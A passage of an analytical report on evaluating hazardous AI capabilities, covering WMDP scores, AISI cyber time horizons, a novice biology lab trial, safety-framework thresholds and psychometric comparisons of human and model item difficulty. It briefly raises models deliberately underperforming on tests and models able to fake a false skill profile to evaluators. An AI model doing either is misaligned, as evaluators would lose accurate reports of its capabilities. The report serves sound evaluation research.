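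Scores on WMDP follow general ability closely. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) summarised the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks with a single number, the first principal component. Its rank correlation with WMDP accuracy was 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for computer security and 0.81 for chemistry. (The paper prints these correlations as negative because it counts higher accuracy as less safe.) Pairs of the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68, but we would expect a summary of 12 benchmarks to correlate more strongly because it contains less noise than any one of them.

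This is good evidence for the first inference when the models differ a lot. The 26 models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that, and across such a wide range, scores on almost any two tests will agree. Among similar models, the agreement can disappear. Meta compared its model CWM with three other openly available models on WMDP's computer-security questions, Cybench's 40 hacking challenges, and ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a website for learning to break into computers.

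| Model | WMDP questions | Cybench challenges | Steps on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 17.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 25.0% | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 25.0% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 27.5% | 41.9% |

The model with the highest WMDP score solved the fewest Cybench challenges, and the one with the lowest score solved the most. On the practice machines, the two models with the higher WMDP scores did better than the other two. Only four challenges separate first place from last on Cybench, so chance may explain much of the reversal. Still, a regulator could not have reliably predicted from WMDP scores alone which of these four models was best at hacking.

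Developers can also deliberately break the link between general ability and WMDP scores. Li and colleagues introduced a training method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, which greatly lowered accuracy on WMDP while mostly preserving performance on ordinary tests. After such training, a high general score overstates the model's knowledge of weapons, and a test of that specific knowledge is a better guide.

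### What a failed test shows

Suppose half of the models with a certain general score have a skill that a hazardous ability requires. The test for the skill misses it 20% of the time and wrongly finds it 5% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 500 have the skill and 100 of those fail the test. Of the 500 without the skill, 475 fail. A model that fails therefore has the skill with probability

100 / (100 + 475) = 17%.

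The failure has lowered the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to 17%, which is useful evidence but far from proof that the skill is absent. A second failure would lower it to 4% if the tests' errors were independent. If both tests used the same unsuitable prompt, the second would fail for the same reason as the first, and the probability would stay at 17%.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. Suppose the model has a much higher general score, and 90% of models with that score have the skill. After the same failed test, the probability that the model has the skill is still 65%. For a model this strong, the most likely explanation for the failure is that the test missed the skill, so the general score can outweigh the failed test. An evaluator who reports only that the model failed leaves out the starting probability, which readers need to estimate whether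 the model has the skill.

The 20% miss rate is an assumption. Evaluators rarely know the true rate, which can depend heavily on how well they elicit a model's abilities. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes cyber tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. On the one long task that GPT-5.5 sometimes failed within the limit, it succeeded every time once AISI removed the limit. A model that deliberately underperforms would raise the miss rate further.

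A negative result can also go out of date before the next model comes out. AISI tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer version, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A developer who had assumed the early version's result would hold for the newer one would have been wrong.

### From stages to the whole activity

Evaluators need each model's results on every stage of a harmful activity, because the separate pass rates don't determine how many models can complete all the stages. Suppose an activity has four stages and 80% of models pass each one. If passing one stage is unrelated to passing another, 41% of models (0.8⁴) can do all four. If the same models pass every stage, 80% can. If each stage stops a different fifth of the models, only 20% can.

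FUSE provides such results for 12 commercial models. Its three measures correlated weakly to moderately, from 0.33 to 0.56. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.8. Jin and colleagues score the second stage by how well a model resists, so the positive correlations mean that models with more hazardous knowledge tended to resist somewhat better. Models that know a lot but resist little, which are the most useful to an attacker, are therefore less common than they would be if knowledge and resistance were unrelated.

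Completing the whole activity can also be harder than completing its parts. Meta's testers gave each model detailed information about the practice machines. Whenever a model failed an intermediate step, they gave it the correct result and let it try the next. With this help, the four models completed 41–54% of the steps on average, but none took full control of any of the ten machines. This could be because the chances of completing each step multiply. A model with an independent 50% chance at each of six steps would complete all six 1.6% of the time. Meta thinks the models also had trouble keeping track of earlier steps and building on them, which would be a separate skill that tests of single steps can't detect.

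Repeated attempts raise a model's chance of completing a task with several stages. Suppose a model succeeds at each of four stages 80% of the time, notices its failures and can try each stage twice. Its chance of passing each stage rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all four rises from 41% to 85%. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. In a cyberattack, a failed attempt might alert the network's defenders, and in a laboratory it might use up a week and an expensive sample.

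Meta's results are also a small reason for caution about ordering stages by human difficulty. Cybench labels its challenges easy, medium or hard according to how quickly people solved them in competitions. Three of Meta's four models had a higher success rate on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, but each of the three solved only one of the eight hard challenges. One success isn't enough to show that a model solved a hard challenge without the skills needed for the medium ones, though we also can't infer from the labels that it needed those skills.

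All four models were well behind leaders such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved most of Cybench by early 2026. The gap Meta found between completing individual steps and completing whole attacks is therefore evidence about weaker models, and may be much smaller for stronger ones.

### Ways around a missing skill

Even a skill that really is missing may not prevent the harm, because something else can take its place.

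Liu and colleagues tried the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant loaded the model's scripts onto the robot and, when a script wouldn't run, gave the model the exact error message. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The success rate was higher than in the simulated version of the task, where the model had a program for checking its scripts but didn't always use it thoroughly. Someone who saw only the simulation might have listed careful self-checking as a prerequisite, but in the laboratory a person could provide this check by relaying errors, without needing to understand the scripts.

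*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes BioMARS, a system that combines AI agents with a two-armed robot. It grew cells about as well as people did by hand. Where such equipment is available, growing cells no longer strictly requires manual skill. Experts often assume that novices can't do laboratory work because it takes practical skill that people learn by watching and doing, and that assumption may not hold for steps a robot can perform.

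The same review distinguishes lone individuals from organised groups. A lone individual who gets good advice from a chatbot may still lack the practical skill and equipment. A group can divide the work among people with different skills, so a model needs to supply only what the group lacks.

Anyone who can download a model can try to restore what its developer removed by training it further. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, left the viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, and Chan and colleagues report that it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Meta released CWM for download, but its tests did not include this kind of harmful retraining.

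Breaking into a company through its software requires finding a flaw, but an attacker who can't find one might instead persuade an employee to reveal a password.

These substitutes raise the earlier estimate of risk. After the failed test, there was still a 17% chance that the model had the skill. If a user could get around a missing skill one time in ten, the chance that this stage would not stop the harm is 17% + 83% × 10%, or about 25%. More testing of the model can lower the 17% but not the 10%, which depends on the user and the available tools.

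A claim that a model lacks a hazardous ability should therefore state the conditions it applies to, as Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability would require. A test can support the claim "This model can't complete the attack in 15 minutes with two basic tools", but "This model can't help anyone carry out the attack" is a broader claim because it covers every tool, user and route.

### A cyber trend that new models exceeded

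AISI's cyber tests are one of the few public records of a hazardous ability over time. The institute measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. Of the six tasks longer than eight hours, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt.

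Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires about five doublings, which would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. AISI published the new results about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 was released, so anyone planning around either trend would have expected much more time. The comparison exaggerates the surprise, though, if other models were already ahead of Sonnet 4.5, and six tasks are too few to measure such long horizons well.

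AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that the trend described past models well, but not whether the next model will follow it. The forecasts for the end of 2025 had the same weakness.

General ability would have been a fair guide to the direction of the trend in cyber skill. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures time horizons for software engineering. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. So cyber skill has grown at about the same rate as a broader skill, as the first inference assumes. We can't tell from either number when a model will become dangerous, because that depends on which tasks matter and how well real targets defend themselves.

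AISI also runs simulated attacks on small corporate networks, which come closer to a direct test. In one, an attacker who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending either network, so the results don't show how the models would do against a company that defends its network.

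The short tasks are becoming too easy to serve as an early warning. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, and it is developing harder proxy tests.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomised trial tested whether high scores on biology benchmarks translate into practical help. By 2025, language models already outperformed specialists on some of these benchmarks. Chan and colleagues report that the best model had scored 43.8% on difficult questions about problems in virology laboratories, while virologists answering within their own specialities had scored 22.1%.

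In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

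| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed cell growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no visible difference in the trial. They also greatly overestimated the success rates of both trial groups.

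With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the forecasts. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they also combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI got further on average, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

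The trial also shows that experts can misjudge which stage is the obstacle, which could lead an evaluator to monitor the wrong skill. Over half of the participants grew cells without AI, though experts had expected this to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Assembling DNA and producing the virus stopped many more people than expected.

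Something similar happened with the first task, measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette. Hong and colleagues had required participants to pass it before starting the others. So many failed at first that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day, and from the tenth day they let people continue without meeting either standard. The change was sensible for an experiment, and it shows that the original requirement was a rule of the trial, which people might have got around in a real laboratory.

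The participants' difficulties suggest why benchmark scores were a poor guide. For DNA assembly, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. The trial measured what a novice and a model could do together, so a model's knowledge might not help if the novice didn't ask for it or couldn't recognise a mistake.

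These results apply to mid-2025 models, mainly the o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 series, with GPT-5 arriving near the end. Newer models may make fewer of the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, because people will also get better at using AI and have better tools.

Other studies found larger effects, mostly on work that novices can do at a computer. Chan and colleagues report in a 2026 study that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of such tasks. According to Transformer's news article on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they used AI.

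These numbers don't contradict the trial, because writing a workable plan is only one stage of the work. There is dispute over how much the remaining stages matter. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis, according to which the need for hands-on skill is overstated and the newest models can also give accurate guidance through the practical work. Novices may still fail to follow accurate guidance, and only another trial with current models could measure how often they succeed.

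### Early indicators in safety frameworks

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they will recognise and manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the approach they recommend, a company chooses measurable stand-ins for a risk, called key risk indicators, and sets a threshold for each. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must have safeguards of a specified strength in place, or pause.

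A score on WMDP or a cyber time horizon can serve as such an indicator. The threshold should lie below the level at which the danger begins, because an ability may appear unexpectedly or grow between tests. The faster models improve, the lower the threshold should be. Suppose a company considers a time horizon of ten hours dangerous and tests its models every six months. If it expects the horizon to double every eight months, it could set the threshold at 5.9 hours. But if the horizon actually doubles every 4.7 months, the threshold should be 4.1 hours. With a threshold of 5.9 hours, a model just below it at one test could be followed by a model with a 14-hour horizon at the next.

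Companies can use prerequisites in what safety researchers call an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause the harm. Meta tested CWM for enabling skills but based its decision mainly on a comparison with other openly available models. Because those models were similarly or more capable, Meta concluded that releasing CWM would add little risk. This argument can be made without knowing which skills are essential, but it depends on the existing models being acceptably safe. If every company reasons this way, the safety standard can gradually loosen as all the models improve.

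The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined were mostly vague about such matters. Their overall scores against the criteria ranged from 8% to 34%. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes choosing indicators and thresholds, was 17%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell how much safety margin a threshold leaves. The researchers note that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and companies may have revised their frameworks since.

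None of these tests or frameworks predicts a hazardous ability from an order of skills inferred from models' answers, and there may be no published study that does. The experts' stages are hypotheses about what a harmful activity requires, and so far evaluators have used them more to organise tests than to make falsifiable predictions. Researchers could try this kind of prediction fairly safely on AISI's simulated networks. They could infer an order of skills from older models' results on the short cyber tasks, use it to predict which of the 32 steps would stop a new model, and check whether the prediction was more accurate than one based on general ability alone.

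## Where model failures differ from human failures

Experts who divide a cyberattack or a virus project into stages mostly know which stages people find hard. School curricula and exam questions are based on the same kind of knowledge. An evaluator who uses these stages, curricula or questions to describe an AI model assumes that a question requires the same skills from a model as from a person. Psychometricians have a way to check this assumption.

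### Differential item functioning

Suppose a group of students and a group of AI models have equal overall ability on a maths test, but 80% of the students and only 30% of the models answer one item correctly. An item that is easier for one group than for another of equal overall ability shows differential item functioning (DIF). Test developers normally look for DIF to find unfair questions, such as a maths problem written in difficult English, which puts second-language learners at a disadvantage unrelated to maths.

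The condition of equal ability matters. If the item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the models' ability is 1.5 units lower than the students', we would expect pass rates of 80% and 30% even if the item measures the same skill in both groups. Analysts therefore compare test takers who got the same number of other items right. One method fits the formula

log-odds of passing = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG,

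where R is the number of other items that the test taker got right, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a model. If β₂ and β₃ are both 0, the group makes no difference. A constant gap between the groups appears in β₂, and a gap that grows or shrinks with ability appears in β₃. In the example, the log-odds are 1.39 for students and −0.85 for models, so a constant gap would give a β₂ of about −2.2.

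This method finds only items that are unusual compared with the rest of the test. If every item were equally biased against models, the analysis would show lower ability for models and no DIF. If many items are biased in different directions, R becomes a poor measure of overall ability.

### Students and chatbots on the same exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied this method to a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and the 40-question maths section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, took both exams. The method flagged ten questions on each.

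Students and chatbots had similar average scores on the chemistry test, at 71% and 76%, but their results on individual questions were very different.

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Whether mass changes in a whole experimental system | 48% | 98% |
| Following a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Interpreting a model of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
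| Using gas volumes measured under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |

Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' pass rates is about −0.07, so a teacher who knew which questions the students found hard could not have used that to predict which ones the chatbots would get wrong.

Two chemistry experts studied the flagged questions and concluded that chatbots do well where formal rules determine the answer and badly where a question depends on a picture, subtle wording or a long calculation. The claim about long calculations is doubtful, because following a solution through several steps is also a long calculation, and the chatbots were much better at it than the students. The experts also knew which group each question favoured before they looked for reasons.

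Zeinfeld and colleagues checked the method by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, so the differences there are unlikely to be chance patterns in the questions. But the 120 chatbot results on each exam came from six chatbots run 20 times each. Repeated runs of one chatbot are much more alike than different students are, and the check can't correct for that. Each chatbot also received the whole exam as one file and returned a list of answers, which may have left it less room for written reasoning than separate prompts for each question. A second statistical method flagged the same 20 questions but with the direction reversed on every one. Its labels are probably switched, since the chemistry pass rates agree with the first method each time.

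### Models answering as themselves

A model can also be more confident in some answers to a question than in others. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 openly available models with people on about 1,050 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from American school tests in reading, history and economics, and from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. For each question, they took the probability that a model assigned to each of the four answer letters, averaged over four orderings of the answers, and compared it with the share of people who had chosen that answer.

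If the same questions were hard for models and people, a model would give the right answer a lower probability on questions that fewer people got right. This pattern was strongest on the Cambridge questions for intermediate learners, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, and the correlations were mostly weaker on other sets. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, several models gave the right answer a higher probability when the question was harder for children.

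The models also failed to predict which wrong answers people would choose. Large models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, so Säuberli and colleagues spread it out with a setting called temperature. For example, a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% into about 61%, 13%, 13% and 13%. But wrong answers to which the model gave equal probability stay equal at any temperature. The researchers compared the adjusted models with a baseline that gives the right answer the same probability on every question and splits the rest evenly. Only a few very large models clearly beat it, and only on the intermediate reading questions. Even these results are a best case for the models, because the researchers chose the best temperature using the same human answers they tested against.

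The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Part of that gap may come from comparing one model's uncertainty with the disagreement among many pupils. The two don't have to match, because when half of all pupils pass a question, each pupil may still be quite sure of an answer. The models also had to answer immediately, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about current leading systems that write out their reasoning.

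### Models judging what people find hard

In another kind of study, models estimate how hard questions are for people without being scored on their own answers. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate, from 1 to 10, the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. The researchers converted the official IRT difficulties, which come from real students' answers, to the same scale, so a difficulty of b = 0 became 5.5 and b = 1 became 7.

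The models systematically rated the questions as easier than they were, and 92% of their largest errors were underestimates. With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations between the models' ratings and the official difficulties ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any of the models did (1.40 to 2.25 points), although it would not have distinguished harder questions from easier ones. The models worked from English translations and written descriptions of the pictures, which probably made their ratings less accurate.

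Newer models don't seem to be better at estimating how hard questions are for students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's ratings had an average correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulties, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 also tended to underestimate difficulty on a reading and writing test. A model that answers nearly every question easily may be poor at judging which ones students find hard.

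Researchers increasingly ask language models to write Q-matrices and skill hierarchies. A model's judgment that one skill is easier than another is weak evidence of which is easier even for people, and these studies didn't test whether it describes the model's own abilities any better.

### Models imitating people

Test developers would like to replace expensive trials on people with models that answer in their place. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) tested this with a survey in which 6,245 Korean adults rated their own computer and phone skills on a four-point scale. Song and Hong gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 1,300 invented profiles that matched the population in age, education, region and sex, and asked it to answer as each person.

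They analysed the answers with the Rasch model, the version of IRT in which all items have the same discrimination. Infit is the squared error of the Rasch model's predictions divided by the squared error expected by chance. Suppose each person in half of a group has a 70% chance of passing an item, and each person in the other half has a 30% chance. The expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per person. If everyone in the stronger half passes and everyone in the weaker half fails, the squared error is only 0.3² = 0.09 per person, and infit is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43. A value near 1 is normal, and a low value means the answers are more regular than those of real people.

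For 12 of the 14 items, the imitated answers had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68. The human values ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. The imitated people also almost never described themselves as completely unable to do something. On the computer items, real people chose the lowest answer 21.5% of the time and the model chose it 0.2% of the time. Even when a profile stated that the person hadn't used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest answer for only 17% of the computer items, compared with 78% for real people who had said the same.

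More detailed instructions can make models much more accurate at imitating pupils. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used a classic fraction subtraction test that 536 pupils had taken. They gave models a profile of the skills each imaginary pupil had mastered. For example, a pupil might be able to subtract simple fractions but not borrow from a whole number. Without profiles, the item difficulties estimated from Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the difficulties for the real pupils. Random profiles raised this to 0.86, and profiles in the same proportions as among the real pupils raised it to 0.90.

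Gemini's own ability to subtract fractions was the same in all three conditions, so imitation studies measure how well a model can portray someone else's skills, not which skills the model itself has. That ability could matter to evaluators because a model that can convincingly answer as if it lacked one skill could also produce a false mastery profile, which would look more natural than random mistakes.

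### Why models fail in unusual places

Several features of language models can make their errors unlike human ones. The clearest recent examples come from a physics test that no model could have memorised. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 21 unpublished multiple-choice questions about relative motion, 30 times each. The 267 first-year physics students who had taken the test averaged 62%. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

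For most other tests, a model may have seen the questions in training and memorised the answers. A guess rate doesn't capture this, because a memorised answer can be right every time, but only on the published version of the question. These chatbots' high scores on the physics test show that memorisation can't explain all of their success.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model passes. The physics test was originally in Italian, and one question's English translation used "comoving", a term that physicists associate with relativity. GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its attempts, although 87% of the students had passed the Italian version. Replacing the word with "attached" raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 80%. Both Gemini models passed every time with either word, so this was a weakness of one model in one setting.

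Pictures caused most of the remaining errors. About 84% of the students correctly answered a question about adding velocities, but GPT-5.2 always failed it because it described the drawing wrongly. It knew enough physics to answer many of the other questions. A Q-matrix for students could reasonably leave out "reading the drawing" because nearly all students can do that, but one for GPT-5.2 would need to include it. Otherwise, analysts would conclude that the model can't add velocities.

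Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into pieces, is another possible cause. A misspelled word that a person reads easily may split into unfamiliar pieces. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which language models graded short answers, lists tokenisation among several likely causes of grading errors, along with children's spelling and sensitivity to the prompt. Agreement among the human graders didn't reliably predict how well models agreed with them.

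Models can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. GPT-5.2 passed a question about a pendulum in free fall in 60% of its attempts. On other questions it was consistently wrong, and it chose the same wrong answer to one about a fluid on a slope 93% of the time. The students' mistakes were spread over more of the wrong answers. DINA would treat an isolated failure as a slip, and slips average out over several attempts. But with its reasoning mode on the highest setting, GPT-5.2 passed the fluid question 90% of the time, so repeating that question 30 times at the original setting would only make the evaluator more certain of a score that depends on the setting.

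Finally, a model may define a concept correctly but fail to use it, which Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) call "potemkin understanding". In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme would rarely do that, so a definition question is a reasonable test of whether people understand the concept. For a model, defining and using the concept may need separate columns in the Q-matrix. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) describes a similar gap between calculating and understanding the concept behind the calculation, but leaves open whether students have it too.

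In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more extensively trained models still made mistakes on tasks that people found easy. On the physics test, some leading models still made such mistakes at the end of 2025, but the mistakes aren't inevitable. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest score on any question was 57%, and the students also found that question hard.

### People and models on one scale

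A single ability scale has to put a person either above or below a model. Suppose an average person solves 90% of a set of visual puzzles and 25% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while a model solves 20% of the puzzles and 80% of the science questions. In one-dimensional item response theory (IRT), discrimination is positive, so the test taker with the higher ability has the higher expected score on both sets. No choice of difficulty or discrimination can reproduce these four results, which are an example of differential item functioning (DIF) at the level of whole benchmarks.

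In August 2026, researchers published an extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index that added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. They had to exclude eight benchmarks that people find easy from the single-scale version. They then fitted a multidimensional IRT model with four skills, which they named after the benchmarks that depended on each most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. On the science scale, the best models were ahead of every human group. On the puzzle scale, they were probably ahead of average people but still behind experts.

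The science result partly reflects how much models can recall. Even an expert knows only part of a field, and the benchmarks test all of it. The human positions are also uncertain, because only 6% of the possible scores were available and the researchers had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill. Even so, four of the ten runs put the human groups in noticeably different places.

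The four-skill model lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version that doesn't allow this, but it did not converge. The extension therefore supports the claim that people and AI models have different skill profiles, but it doesn't show which skills each task requires.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon also relies on people to order tasks for models. Like AISI, METR measures a task's length by human working time. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate. In simplified form,

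P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human working time and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A time horizon of an hour therefore doesn't mean that a model can work for an hour, since it may finish such tasks in minutes.

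In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This fourfold gap corresponds to β = 1, and the curve then predicts 20% success on four-hour tasks. If the model's success had depended more sharply on human completion time, with β = 4, the 80% horizon would have been 42 minutes. The wide gap means that many tasks were much harder or easier for the model than expected from their length, or that its results varied between attempts.

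A model at its 50% horizon may pass each task on half of its attempts, or it may always pass half of the tasks and always fail the rest. In the first case, a user who can recognise a right answer can try again. In the second, trying again doesn't help, and the evaluator needs to find out what the failed tasks have in common. The physics test had questions of both kinds. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart from repeated results on each task, but not from the two horizons alone.

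The time a task takes humans is still a sensible measure for comparing models over several years. It doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested, and longer tasks are harder for models on average. It is much less suitable for predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task. A model may take a few seconds to read a large body of code that would take a person most of a day, but be unable to solve a visual puzzle that a person solves at a glance.

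### How far a human order carries over

In many studies, the same things are hard for people and models. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos in which GPT-3.5's right and wrong answers alone put algebra questions in almost the same order of difficulty as people did. *HUME* (2025) compared people with models on 19 combinations of task and language, and *RIDE* (2025) compared human ratings of maths problems with the accuracy of 35 models. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), difficulty estimated from models' answers to 500 maths problems generally rose with the five levels people had assigned, with exceptions in geometry and algebra.

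| Material | What the study compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | People and GPT-3.5 | 0.87 |
| 19 language tasks (*HUME*) | People's and models' scores | 0.52 |
| Maths problems (*RIDE*) | Human ratings and difficulty for models | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Intermediate English reading (Säuberli and colleagues) | People's success and models' confidence | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Chemistry questions (Zeinfeld and colleagues) | Students' and chatbots' pass rates | −0.07 |

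Other evidence is less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from many models' answers and found little or no positive correlation with human measures of difficulty on most of its datasets. *RIDE* reports correlations with human ratings of 0.52 for models' average accuracy and 0.34 for IRT difficulty, but it also describes error rates and IRT difficulty as similarly related to those ratings, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. The *HUME* correlation of 0.52 is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

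Differences in the test questions probably explain part of the disagreement. If a set runs from one-step sums to olympiad problems, almost any two test takers will agree about which are harder. If the questions all come from the same school year, small differences in wording or format matter more. The way human difficulty is measured also matters, because a rating or a school grade measures difficulty less directly than a pass rate does.

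Even for the same models, the order of problems by difficulty changes with the language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested 102 models on the same 250 school maths problems, translated into 11 languages. The rank correlation between difficulties in two languages averaged 0.50, and was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. The mathematics was the same in every language, so a correlation of 0.5 between people and models doesn't prove that they use different mathematical skills. Much of the difference may come from reading the problem.

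A correlation of 0.5 between human and model difficulty is useful but leaves many errors. If difficulties follow bell curves, the question that is harder for people in a randomly chosen pair is also harder for models two times out of three. A chain of six skills contains 15 pairs, so a human ordering with this accuracy would put about five pairs in the wrong order for a model. A correlation of 0.87 would reduce that to between two and three.

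These numbers concern only which skills are easier. A human curriculum usually makes the stronger claim that one skill is necessary for learning or using another, and that claim can fail for models in two ways. The curriculum may leave out a skill that every pupil has but a model may lack, such as reading a drawing. It may also include a step that people need because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, but that a model may be able to skip. The composites that emerged before their parts during training may be examples of this second failure.

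A human curriculum is a good source of hypotheses about the prerequisites of a model's skills, because people have already divided subjects into parts, and some of those divisions follow from the subject itself. Researchers can test these hypotheses with training experiments, provided they measure each skill with several wordings and formats so that they don't mistake trouble reading a question for a missing skill. Experts' lists of the stages of a hazardous activity are also hypotheses to test, since a stage that stops most human novices may not stop a model.

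## What data the methods need

Testing a human list of skills or stages on AI models requires results from many different models, and there are far fewer models than people. In one study, 931 students took Zeinfeld and colleagues' 22-question chemistry test, or about 42 students per question. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models and 5,255 items, or about 27 items per model. Evaluators can write more items or ask the same ones again, but this doesn't increase the number of independently developed models.

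In the Fonseca Rivera study, the researchers measured how much the shortage of models distorts their estimates. The study's items score safety behaviour rather than capability, but a capability test with as few models would face the same statistical problems.

### Why items look better than they are

Suppose ten models answer an item, and the five most able pass while the rest fail. The two-parameter formula fits this pattern better as the item's discrimination rises. If the nearest models are half a unit above and below the item's difficulty, a discrimination of 2 gives them a 73% and a 27% chance of passing. A discrimination of 10 gives them 99% and 1%, which is closer to what happened. No finite value fits best, so the estimate grows until the program stops. A clean split among ten models may be luck, and with a thousand test takers at least one would almost certainly break the pattern.

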